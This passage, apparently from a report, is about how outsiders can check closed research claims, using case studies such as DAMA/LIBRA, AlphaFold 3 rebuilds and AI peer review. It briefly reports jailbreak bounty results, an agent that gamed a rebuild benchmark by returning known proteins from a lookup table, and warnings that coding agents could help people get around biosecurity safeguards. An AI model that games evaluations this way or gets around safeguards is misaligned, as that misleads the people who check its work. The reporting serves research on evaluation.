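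Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had left out pre-training, in which the system is first trained on other chips. They said the team had also used much less computing power and stopped training too early. In their own tests, removing the starting positions made no difference. They noted that another prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

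*Nature* put a warning on the paper in September 2023 while it investigated, and retracted a favourable commentary that Kahng had written in 2021. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method, and Google released a pre-trained model. The Google researchers say *Nature* found entirely in their favour.

Google is right that the San Diego team didn't test the method as the paper described it, but the team couldn't have, because the designs used for pre-training were secret. Google's use of the system for its own chips is good evidence that it is useful, but not that it beats the best alternatives. A contest like CASP could have compared it with those alternatives much sooner. Outsiders would have chosen new chips, Google and its rivals would have submitted layouts by a deadline, and a neutral team would have measured them all with the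 same software.

### Agreeing in advance what would count

The two sides in the chip dispute argued about the rules after seeing the results. In an adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, rivals design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side.

The Cogitate Consortium published a large example, a test of two theories of consciousness, in *Nature* in April 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network including the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts affect one another, and the theory's supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory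 collected the data. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Both theories failed in part. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image, but it predicted lasting synchrony between areas there, which the researchers didn't find. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, which they mostly didn't find. The front of the brain also carried less detail about the images than the theory's supporters had expected.

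Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters could still argue that a failed prediction wasn't central to the theory, or that the instruments weren't sensitive enough, but they couldn't deny having made it. A company that claims its method reduces invented citations would find a failed prediction much harder to explain away, because the claim is itself a prediction about a number.

### Paying people to find errors

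Critics usually work unpaid, but some researchers have paid them. In 2020, the psychologist Nicholas Coles and colleagues paid five scientists to look for problems in a draft paper and its materials, plus a bonus for each critical problem. They received more than 100 reports, and a neutral arbiter judged 18 of the problems critical. ERROR, a programme that researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, pays people to check influential published papers, and pays more for serious errors. The first paper's reviewer found only minor errors. Authors have to agree to take part, and those with messy files are probably less likely to agree.

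A bounty can also test a closed system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past its model's safeguards that worked on a whole set of forbidden questions. The company reported that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying and that none succeeded. In February 2025, it opened a newer version to the public. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

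An unclaimed bounty means little if the prize is too small. For someone whose time is worth $50 an hour, a 20-hour search with a 10 percent chance of success makes financial sense only if the prize is at least $10,000. Companies that cite an unclaimed bounty should therefore report the prize, the number of people who tried and the hours they spent.

### A critics' test for the citation experiment

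In the running example, the company claims a fall from 12 to 9 percent. It first commits to both models, so it can't tune the new one or spoil the old one afterwards. The critics then write the questions. Librarians and researchers who doubt the claim would be good critics, because they know which subjects have obscure literature.

If the critics write only trap questions, they will test a different claim from the one the company made. The two sides should first agree on the kind of question, such as one a graduate student might ask when starting a literature review. The critics then write twice as many questions as the test needs, and the outside party picks half at random and saves the rest for a second test. Critics can also submit trap questions for a separate prize, but those don't count towards the main score.

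Both models should answer the same questions, because this reduces the number needed. Suppose that both models invent a citation on 6 percent of the questions, the old model alone does so on another 6 percent, and the new model alone does so on 3 percent. About 1,050 questions would then give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. With separate questions, each model would need about 2,200.

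Many writers are better than a few because one person's questions tend to resemble each other. If the results on any two questions by the same writer have a correlation of just 0.02, 50 questions per writer would raise the total needed to about 2,100. With ten per writer, the total would be about 1,240 questions from around 124 people.

The main score is the share of answers with at least one invented citation. Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer look up every reference. They should also count the real, relevant references, because a model could avoid inventing citations by citing nothing.

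Before the test, both sides sign a rule for reading the result. If the rate falls by less than 1 point, the company withdraws its claim. If it falls by more than 2 points, the critics accept that the new model invents fewer citations. Anything in between is undecided, and the outside party can run a second test with the saved questions. If the true fall is 3 points, the company has about an 86 percent chance of winning and a 1.5 percent chance of losing. If there is no true difference, the critics have about the same chances.

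The company should return the answers within two hours. Checking 1,240 answers by hand at five minutes each would take over 100 hours, so the deadline largely rules out human help. The company could still use another program to delete doubtful citations. Preventing that would require an observer or a proof that the committed model wrote the answers. The critics' test also can't show that the training method caused the improvement, because that requires training more models.

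## Rebuilding the experiment outside

If the company has described its new training method, outsiders can try it on their own models to find out whether it caused the fall in invented citations. These models will usually be smaller than the company's and trained on different data.

### When an imperfect copy is informative

An outside laboratory might apply the method to a small open model and see no improvement. That could be because the method doesn't work, because it works only in large models, or because the laboratory's test was too small to detect the effect. The result is strong evidence against the company's claim only if the laboratory's experiment would probably have shown an improvement had the claim been true.

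Say a reader starts out thinking that the claim has an even chance of being true. The laboratory asks each model 2,200 questions, which is enough to detect a real fall from 12 to 9 percent nine times out of ten. If the method is useless, the laboratory has a 2.5 percent chance of seeing a significant improvement by luck. The reader's belief should then change as follows:

| Chance that a real effect carries over to the copy | Belief in the claim if the copy fails | Belief if the copy succeeds |
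|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 13 percent | 97 percent |
| 70 percent | 27 percent | 96 percent |
| 30 percent | 42 percent | 92 percent |

If an outside laboratory reproduces the result, even with a crude copy of the experiment, that is strong evidence for the claim, because this rarely happens by chance (provided that the laboratory reports all its attempts). Failing to reproduce the result is only weak evidence against the claim unless the copy is close.

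A small model is a fair test of the claim that a method reduces invented citations "in language models", but hardly a test of the claim that it does so "in our largest model". The company should therefore say in its paper how small a model can be and still show the effect. Otherwise it can switch to the narrower claim after an outside replication on a small model fails.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes notice when researchers had planted a concept in their internal activity. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt to find the same ability in a large open model. The paper notes that Lindsey's data fit three claims: that large trained models have this ability in general, that Anthropic's training produces it, or that only the most advanced Claude models have it. The failure is evidence against only the first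 claim, and it is modest evidence because the author tested two concepts on a compressed version of one model.

### DAMA/LIBRA

Physicists have spent many years rebuilding a dark matter experiment whose owners never released their full data. Dark matter is the unseen material that seems to make up about 27 percent of the universe. If dark matter particles fill the galaxy, the Earth should run into more of them in June than in December, because in June its motion around the Sun adds to the Sun's motion through the galaxy.

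In 1997, the DAMA collaboration reported a yearly cycle of this kind in flashes of light from sodium iodide crystals at Gran Sasso, the underground laboratory that later housed OPERA. Its larger successor, DAMA/LIBRA, took data until 2024 and recorded the same cycle. Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, put its significance at 13.7 sigma, which rules out chance, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the data.

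Much more sensitive detectors made of other materials, such as liquid xenon, found nothing. This didn't settle the question, because dark matter might interact differently with sodium or iodine than with xenon. In *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026) tried a wide range of possible interactions and still couldn't reconcile DAMA with the other experiments. But a defender of DAMA could always propose another interaction.

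Two groups removed that objection by building their detectors from sodium iodide, as DAMA had. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from 2016 to 2023, and ANAIS-112 ran in Spain from 2017 to January 2026. Their crystals were less pure than DAMA's, so they recorded more background events. In ANAIS, DAMA's signal would have made the count rise and fall by only about a third of a percent. To check that they could detect this, the groups added the signal to about 10,000 simulated experiments, and their analysis recovered about 96 percent of it on average.

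Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, combined about six years of data from each detector. The table gives the size of the rhythm in counts per day, per tonne of detector and per keV (a unit of energy), for two energy ranges:

| Experiment | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|
| DAMA/LIBRA | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
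| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

The combined result excludes DAMA's signal at 4.7 sigma in the first range and 3.5 sigma in the second. *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review from November, still cites the six-year data. The full ANAIS data should allow a test at about 5 sigma.

The main remaining objection is that the crystals may respond differently. A dark matter particle would probably hit an atomic nucleus, which produces less light than an electron with the same energy. DAMA found that sodium nuclei in its crystals produce 30 percent as much light, whereas ANAIS measured 21 percent in its own. A collision that DAMA records at 6 keV would therefore appear in ANAIS at about 4 keV. ANAIS searched the range corresponding to DAMA's 2–6 keV and again found no rhythm, which conflicts with DAMA's result at 4.2 sigma. It can't fully check DAMA's 1–6 keV range,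 because the faintest collisions would fall below its threshold. Physicists also don't know whether the percentage varies between sodium iodide crystals, and ANAIS and COSINE-100 bought their crystals from the same manufacturer.

Italy's nuclear physics institute now has DAMA's detectors, so outsiders could measure their response directly. COSINUS, a new experiment at Gran Sasso, will measure heat as well as light. According to *COSINUS model-independent sensitivity to the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (2025), its test would depend very little on the disputed percentage. Another project, SABRE, plans one detector in Italy and one in Australia. Dark matter should produce the same June peak in both, while a weather effect should differ between the hemispheres.

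DAMA's signal is almost certainly not dark matter, but nobody knows what caused it. One possible cause is DAMA's analysis, which subtracts each year's average count and can turn a slowly changing background into a yearly cycle. When COSINE-100 analysed its own data in a similar way, it got a cycle about as large as DAMA's but with the peaks and troughs reversed, because its background was falling as radioactive impurities decayed. This could explain DAMA's result only if DAMA's background had risen steadily, which physicists have no good reason to expect. DAMA's full data could show whether it did. Martinez and her co-authors, who belong to the two rival collaborations, note that both have put their processed data online.

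### AlphaFold 3

Biologists rebuilt AlphaFold 3 within months of its publication. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had published the system in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, as the successor to AlphaFold 2, which won the CASP contest. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. The paper included pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the method, but not the program, although *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a short list of small molecules, so they could not use it to test new drug candidates.

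Hundreds of scientists signed a letter to *Nature* protesting the publication of the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. One of the letter's organisers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code but did not get it. *Nature*'s editors replied that companies pay for much of the world's research and that the journal wanted them to publish it. Within days of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on November 11. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could request the model weights.

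By then, several groups had used the published description to build their own versions. Baidu had released HelixFold3 in August, and the start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1 in September. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely. On a standard set of 428 protein structures, Chai-1 placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position 77 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. The difference is well within chance variation, so Chai-1's result strongly supported DeepMind's claim about what the method can do.

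Outsiders also used the open versions to find a weakness. In 2025, researchers in Basel tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and ByteDance's version, Protenix, on newer structures. All four did much worse when the molecule and its binding site were unlike anything in their training data. The researchers couldn't have run this test on the original website, because it accepted so few molecules.

The rebuilders had the detailed description and a public database of the protein structures that DeepMind had used for training, two advantages that outsiders often lack. Isomorphic Labs has since become more secretive. In February 2026, it reported that its new drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test, but it kept the code and weights private and didn't explain the method in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it.

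### AI agents as rebuilders

AI agents are making rebuilds much easier. Retraining AlphaFold 2 from scratch took dozens of academics, according to *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group SecureBio. In the test, four AI agents tried to rebuild parts of three biological AI tools without internet access. Each agent got the original training data or a substitute, a description of the tool, and 12 hours on one modest chip. The table shows the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over three attempts in which the agent had the full paper.

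| Agent | Closed-source molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

The attempts cost about $13 to $31 each on average, but the scores make the rebuilds look better than they were. The molecule designer's score was the share of its molecules that were chemically valid, which was easy to push close to the maximum. RFdiffusion3 invents new protein shapes, but GPT-5.6 Sol matched its score by returning known proteins from a lookup table. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60 percent of RFdiffusion3's score, but nearly all their proteins lacked β-sheets, a common structural element found in 98 of 100 RFdiffusion3 proteins. Anyone who uses an agent to check a company's claim should also measure something the agent wasn't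 trying to improve.

Failed rebuilds also need careful interpretation. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's official training code for the same 12 hours, it also scored zero. An agent's failure under those conditions is therefore almost no evidence about whether the original tool works.

Agents may also remember the original. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of recalled details in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years, but in only 3 of 24 attempts to rebuild the closed-source tool. A rebuild from memory can repeat the original's mistakes, so it is a weaker check than a rebuild from a description.

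In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, to replicate published experiments. They took 310 results figures from 100 papers, removed each figure, and asked agents to recreate it by rerunning the experiment. The agents had an hour and a seventh of a powerful chip, so they often had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the paper's claim. An AI judge scored the results on five criteria, including whether the agent had tested what the paper described and whether it had cheated. Faraday, which directs GPT-5.5 to write its code, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks and 60 percent of tasks from other sciences, which it hadn't trained on.

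Those percentages compare agents with one another and don't measure how many of the papers' findings held up. Some agents may have known the missing figures, since the papers were famous and the agents had internet access. But Faraday's main skill, choosing a small experiment that still tests the original claim, is what an outsider needs when only a company can afford the full experiment.

### The ICML check

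Rebuilding would matter less if outsiders could run the original code, but they often can't, even when the research is open. In July 2026, SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published a check of all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. These papers were the top 0.7 percent of 23,918 submissions. SAI's system downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments, and compares the results with the paper's claims.

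According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. Only 34 reproduced more than 40 percent of the paper's claims, and 8 reproduced more than 80 percent. In one case, the paper listed the share of model parameters trained by its method as 0.77 percent, but the share in the released model was 6.31 percent.

This doesn't mean that 97 of the 105 papers were wrong. SAI reproduced about 30 percent of the median paper's claims, but that figure counts claims as not reproduced when SAI didn't run the experiment, stopped it early or lacked the hardware for it. Without those, the median rose to between 42 and 50 percent. Many failures were also caused by missing files and broken software, which leave a claim unverified, not false.

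Cost is another obstacle. SAI estimated that fully rerunning a paper's experiments would cost a median of about $8,900 at public cloud prices. Seventeen papers would cost over $100,000 each, and one nearly $2.2 million. AI can reduce some of these costs. Schwartz and colleagues found 496 economics articles in which their workflow could make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Those speedups came mostly from better programming, though, and training a large model still takes a lot of computing.

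### A failed replication or a changed subject

Four of the ICML papers relied on models that their owners have since withdrawn. If someone repeats those experiments on newer models and gets a different result, the change of model may be the only reason.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had strengthened.

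One of the expired findings resembles the company's citation experiment. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. They were right about that model, but when Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newer models rarely invented a citation.

The expired findings were mostly about mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters. Findings about models' preferences and judgement lasted longer. For example, AI judges now favour their own output more strongly. Some older safety findings also hold. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release would…* reports that Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still give similar results with GPT-5.5.

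A checker should run the same test on the original model and the new one to tell a changed subject from a failed replication. If the effect appears only in the original model, the subject has changed. If it appears in neither, the original finding is in doubt. If the company has deleted the original model, outsiders can't make this comparison and may wrongly blame or excuse the company.

A new model can also make an effect too small for the original test to detect. Suppose the company's method cuts invented citations by a quarter, but next year's models invent them in only 1 percent of answers. The method would lower the rate to 0.75 percent, and a test would need about 29,000 answers per model, instead of 2,200, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory that repeated the original test with 2,200 would probably miss the difference and might wrongly conclude that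 the method doesn't work.

### The security objection

A description that lets a critic rebuild a tool also helps someone who wants to misuse it. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also warns that AI systems may be able to approximate restricted tools using published papers and public data.

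This is a serious objection for tools that could help someone design a dangerous virus, but withholding details may protect such tools less than their owners hope. In AISI's test, agents that had read only the abstract of the closed-source tool's paper came as close to the tool's score as agents that had read the whole paper. For ProteinMPNN, though, reading the full paper raised the average score from 84.5 to 92.2 percent. A company that publishes only an abstract would make its work much harder to check, while a capable agent might still rebuild part of the tool.

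Controlling dangerous data, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest exploring, is better than having companies publish even less. Their agents had suitable training data, so the test doesn't show what the agents could have built without it. Developers can also remove dangerous data before training a model they plan to release. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, because people may be able to restore the missing abilities with further training.

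Outsiders can often check a claim without running the dangerous version of the experiment. If a company claims that a new training method improves protein design, it can publish the method with a small dataset of harmless proteins and say how much improvement a small model should show. Trusted checkers could test the full version in a secure facility, but they would need tools that don't refuse the work. Claude Fable 5 refused AISI's rebuilding tasks, and refusals that stop attackers can also stop checkers.

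Most findings raise no such danger. A method that makes language models invent fewer citations would be little use to a terrorist. A company that keeps such a method secret is probably worried about competitors, and editors should not accept security as the reason for secrecy.

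## Peer review and the judgement of how much to believe

An editor usually has a few months to decide on a manuscript, and can't spend eleven weeks inside the company or wait for another laboratory to rebuild the experiment. The editor has to decide using the paper, the reports of two or three referees, and whatever the company agrees to hand over.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers plant in papers to test them. In one test, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that in research of this kind, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none. If three such reviewers worked independently,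 all three would miss a typical major error about 30 percent of the time.

AI reviewers now do better on planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something from a paper. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. This is a problem for anyone reviewing a closed pipeline, because undisclosed attempts are also omissions.

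How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on which system an editor uses and what instructions it gets. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems caught 71 percent in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. Claude Code, a coding agent, caught 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when simply asked to write a referee report, and 61 percent when given detailed instructions. Older open models do far worse. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two, which caught 12 percent, or 22 percent when told to verify the paper's claims.

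For most systems in Zubeldia's test, under 10 percent of complaints were false alarms. But on papers with no planted errors, 30 percent of the complaints about mathematics were wrong in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, so an editor should check such a complaint before rejecting a paper over it.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones, so expert ratings of AI reviews of real manuscripts are also useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined score for correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 got 60 percent and the best human reviewer of each paper got 48 percent. But two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21 percent of their points, compared with 3 percent for two humans. An editor with three human referees would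 therefore gain more from adding one AI reviewer than from replacing the humans with three AI reviewers.

Neither kind of reviewer can tell much about an experiment from the paper alone. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that judges from a paper's text whether its results are reproducible, and it was right 61 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did no better than chance until it had the logs and code as well as the paper.

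A list of what a paper should contain also helps reviewers notice omissions. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist tool. They correctly classified an average of 6.4 of nine reporting items per paper, compared with 5.0 for the usual review process.

### What referees changed in DeepSeek's paper

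DeepSeek-R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and *Nature* published the company's paper about the model on September 17, 2025.

In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added details about its safety and the kinds of data it was trained on, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplementary material disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the base model's training data probably included some AI-written text from the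 web.

These were real improvements, but the referees had to take some of the answers on trust. DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so nobody could directly check its denial about OpenAI. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure the denial was true, but said other laboratories' replication attempts suggested the recipe worked well enough without copying.

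Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that a good benchmark score can't show whether a model reasoned or remembered the answers. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance researcher, criticizes the published paper for still not explaining where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected them, and notes that the safety tests were static, whereas real attackers adapt.

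R1 was also an unusually easy case because anyone could download the model, and other laboratories had spent months trying the method before the paper appeared. Referees of a paper about an unreleased model can ask for the same clarifications, but no one outside the company can test the answers.

### What journals accept as an excuse

Most large journals now have rules about sharing data and code, with exceptions that a company could try to use. PLOS Biology's *Code Availability*, in force since January 2026, exempts authors who face legal or ethical restrictions, including contracts, or whose code could be dangerous, but it doesn't list commercial advantage as a reason. Authors with an exemption should name a third party to handle requests for the code, and the journal may reject a paper if its central code can't be shared.

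The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* lets authors withhold data only when there are "valid constraints outside the authors' control". Even then, they normally have to publish the code, keep the data for at least five years and help people who try to replicate the work. A company that owns its model controls who can use it, so a strict editor would not grant the company this exception.

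Management Science's *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* (2019), revised in April 2026, is more lenient, letting authors propose an alternative to full disclosure if their data fall under a secrecy agreement or took a lot of time or money to compile. They might disguise the data, publish a random subset or delay release by up to two years. The published paper then carries a note that the journal approved an alternative plan.

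*Science* requires authors to make all data and code available, with exceptions for reasons such as security and privacy, according to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025). Springer Nature's *Our Code Policy* entitles referees to request code, and *Nature* journals require authors to submit it for review. Even so, a referee asked for AlphaFold 3's code and did not receive it.

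Journal rules on data sharing don't guarantee that authors share their files. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* found that of 2,680 *Science* articles from 2021 to 2024, all had a statement about data, but only 69 percent shared data online or in the supplement. Many authors also left out code that others would need. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* found that enforceable data requirements were still uncommon among 171 journals in that field.

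These rules mainly concern the files behind the published result. A company could follow them fully without mentioning the thirty-nine methods that failed.

### An editor's five choices

The editor can reject the paper. This treats companies like everyone else and gives them a reason to disclose more. But the company will probably publish the result on its own website, where no referee can make it tone down its language or explain its data. Management Science tells its editors to weigh this drawback. Rejection makes most sense when nobody can check the main claim and the company refuses even the disclosures it could make without losing anything.

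Requiring access for referees can produce much better evidence, since a referee in the citation experiment could put new questions to both models. But referees are unpaid, may work for competitors, and are usually anonymous, so readers would have to trust someone they can't identify. The journal should at least publish what the referee ran and the results. The company should also commit to its models beforehand.

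A third-party certificate avoids some of these problems. The American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* describes a good procedure for confidential data. The checker must have had no part in the project, disclose any conflicts of interest, and take the code and instructions from the journal's archive, never from the author. The checker then reports every contact with the author. But as with the French certificates, this establishes only that the files produce the published numbers, so it wouldn't expose faked answers or a lucky training run.

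The editor can also publish only the part that outsiders can check. For the October mathematics release, that would mean the proofs without the claims about single prompts and computing time. For the citation experiment, it would mean the 2,000 answers and a recount, without the claim that the pipeline worked alone. The journal then vouches only for what it has seen. But these deletions may remove the measurement itself, and the company can still make the deleted claims in a press release that mentions the journal. The editor should get the company to agree not to do that.

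Finally, the editor can publish the whole paper with a label that names what nobody checked. Readers get all the information and can judge it for themselves. The risk is that they ignore the label, especially a vague one. The notice on Study 329 warned readers without telling them what was wrong, and a note that a journal approved an "alternative disclosure plan" isn't much better. A useful label for the citation paper would appear in the abstract and say something like this:

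Referees repeated the count of invented citations in 2,000 published answers, but nobody outside the company ran either model. The company did not say how many other methods it tried.

For most closed-pipeline papers, a specific label is probably the best choice, because it takes little effort and loses nothing. If doctors, regulators or other companies are likely to act on the result, the editor should insist on access too. An editor who can't get access can still publish the part that can be checked.

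### What silence suggests

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate versions of an argument for treating a company's silence as a bad sign. Suppose readers know that a company tried between one and forty methods and consider every number equally likely. If the company doesn't give the number, readers will assume about twenty, so any company that tried fewer would do better to give it. Readers will then assume that a silent company tried between twenty and forty, or about thirty on average. Now a company that tried twenty-five also has a reason to give its number. This continues until only companies that tried all forty stay silent.

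The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that the company can't lie without getting caught, and that readers know the company has the information and are suspicious enough to draw the conclusion. Each assumption can fail. For example, a company that kept poor logs may not know how many methods it tried.

The assumption about cost fails when disclosure helps competitors. To see how much this matters, suppose findings are worth anything from 0 to 100 to the companies that publish them, if readers know their true quality, and that every value is equally likely. Showing the evidence costs a company 20, because rivals learn from it. Companies with findings below some value *t* will stay silent, and readers will treat a silent company's finding as average for that group, or *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* does equally well either way, so

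t − 20 = t/2, which gives t = 40.

Readers should therefore value a silent company's finding at 20 on average. If showing the evidence were free, they would value it at almost nothing. If showing it costs 50 or more, no company will do so, and readers can learn nothing about quality from silence.

Danger also makes a refusal to share evidence harder to interpret. A responsible company with excellent evidence might withhold details of an experiment on viruses, and a company with poor evidence could give the same excuse. Showing the evidence to a trusted checker under a secrecy agreement makes disclosure safer for both, so an honest company has much less reason to refuse.

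An editor should therefore judge each omission separately. A company that keeps its training recipe secret may just be protecting its business. But disclosing the number of methods it tried, the date of its plan and the number of answers it excluded would barely help a competitor and wouldn't help a terrorist at all. If a company keeps good logs but won't provide these details when an editor asks, the editor should assume that they are embarrassing.

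### How far to believe the citation result

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing number matters. Before seeing the result, a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the reported method works and an 80 percent chance that none of the forty methods tried does. A method that works gives a result as good as the published one 80 percent of the time. To decide how much to believe the claim, the reader multiplies each starting chance by the chance of seeing the evidence in that case, then divides the figure for "works" by the sum of the two.

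With one registered attempt, a useless method would do this well 1.4 percent of the time:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.014) = 0.160 / 0.171 ≈ 93 percent.

With forty undisclosed attempts, the chance of a false result this good is 44 percent, so the second figure in the total grows from 0.011 to 0.352. The table continues from there:

| Evidence | Method works | No method works | Belief that it works |
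|---|---|---|---|
| One registered attempt | 0.160 | 0.80 × 0.014 = 0.011 | 93% |
| Best of forty undisclosed attempts | 0.160 | 0.80 × 0.44 = 0.352 | 31% |
| Best of forty, then an independent repeat succeeds | 0.160 × 0.80 = 0.128 | 0.352 × 0.05 = 0.018 | 88% |
| Best of forty, then an independent repeat fails | 0.160 × 0.20 = 0.032 | 0.352 × 0.95 = 0.334 | 9% |

The repeat in the table detects a real effect 80 percent of the time and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. It is very valuable because a positive result raises belief from 31 to 88 percent, even if nobody learns how many methods the company tried.

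But the 5 percent false-positive rate applies only if the repeat doesn't share the original's flaws. Suppose the second team tests the same model, which produced the original result by luck, or uses the same faulty grader, so that half of all false results are certain to recur. The repeat's false-positive rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5 percent, and belief rises only to 41 percent. If just a tenth of false results carry over, belief reaches 71 percent instead of 88. If the second team only recounts the same answers, its agreement is guaranteed and belief stays at 31 percent.

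A reader who thought one attempt and forty attempts equally likely before seeing the result should be 47 percent confident in the claim. This is lower than 62 percent, the average of 93 percent for one attempt and 31 percent for forty, because a result this good is a sign that the company made many attempts.

The other numbers are rough too. If the method's true benefit is exactly 3 points, a test with 1,000 answers per arm would produce a result this good only half the time, which lowers the first two beliefs to 90 and 22 percent. A sceptic who started with 5 percent belief would rise to 75 percent after one registered attempt, but only to 9 percent after forty undisclosed ones.

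The 1.4 percent also accounts only for luck. If one in fifty companies with a useless method would fake the numbers or make a serious mistake, one registered attempt justifies 85 percent confidence instead of 93. A bigger sample then helps less than letting someone outside the company look at the raw answers.

### A checklist

These questions are for a referee, editor or reader who has the paper and perhaps an email address for the company.

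1. Is the claim about an object, a measurement, the process, or a search that found nothing? If it is about an object, check the object and skip to the table.
2. How many methods did the company try, and did it register its plan first? If it won't say, assume many.
3. Who chose the test questions, and had the company already committed to its models?
4. Who outside the company has seen the raw outputs, and did they choose which ones to look at?
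5. Has anyone repeated the measurement? What did the repeat share with the original?
6. What did the company withhold, and would showing it have cost anything?
7. Which person checked the pipeline's work and will answer for it? Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, found that their agents produced results faster than they could review them, so nobody should assume that the authors have checked everything.

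How strongly we need to believe a claim before acting on it depends on what happens if the claim is false. If acting on a false claim loses L and acting on a true one gains G, acting makes sense when belief is above L / (L + G).

| Decision about the citation method | Loss compared with gain | Belief needed | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try it on a small model | One-tenth | 9% | A clear description |
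| Use it in an ordinary product | Equal | 50% | A registered test or an independent repeat |
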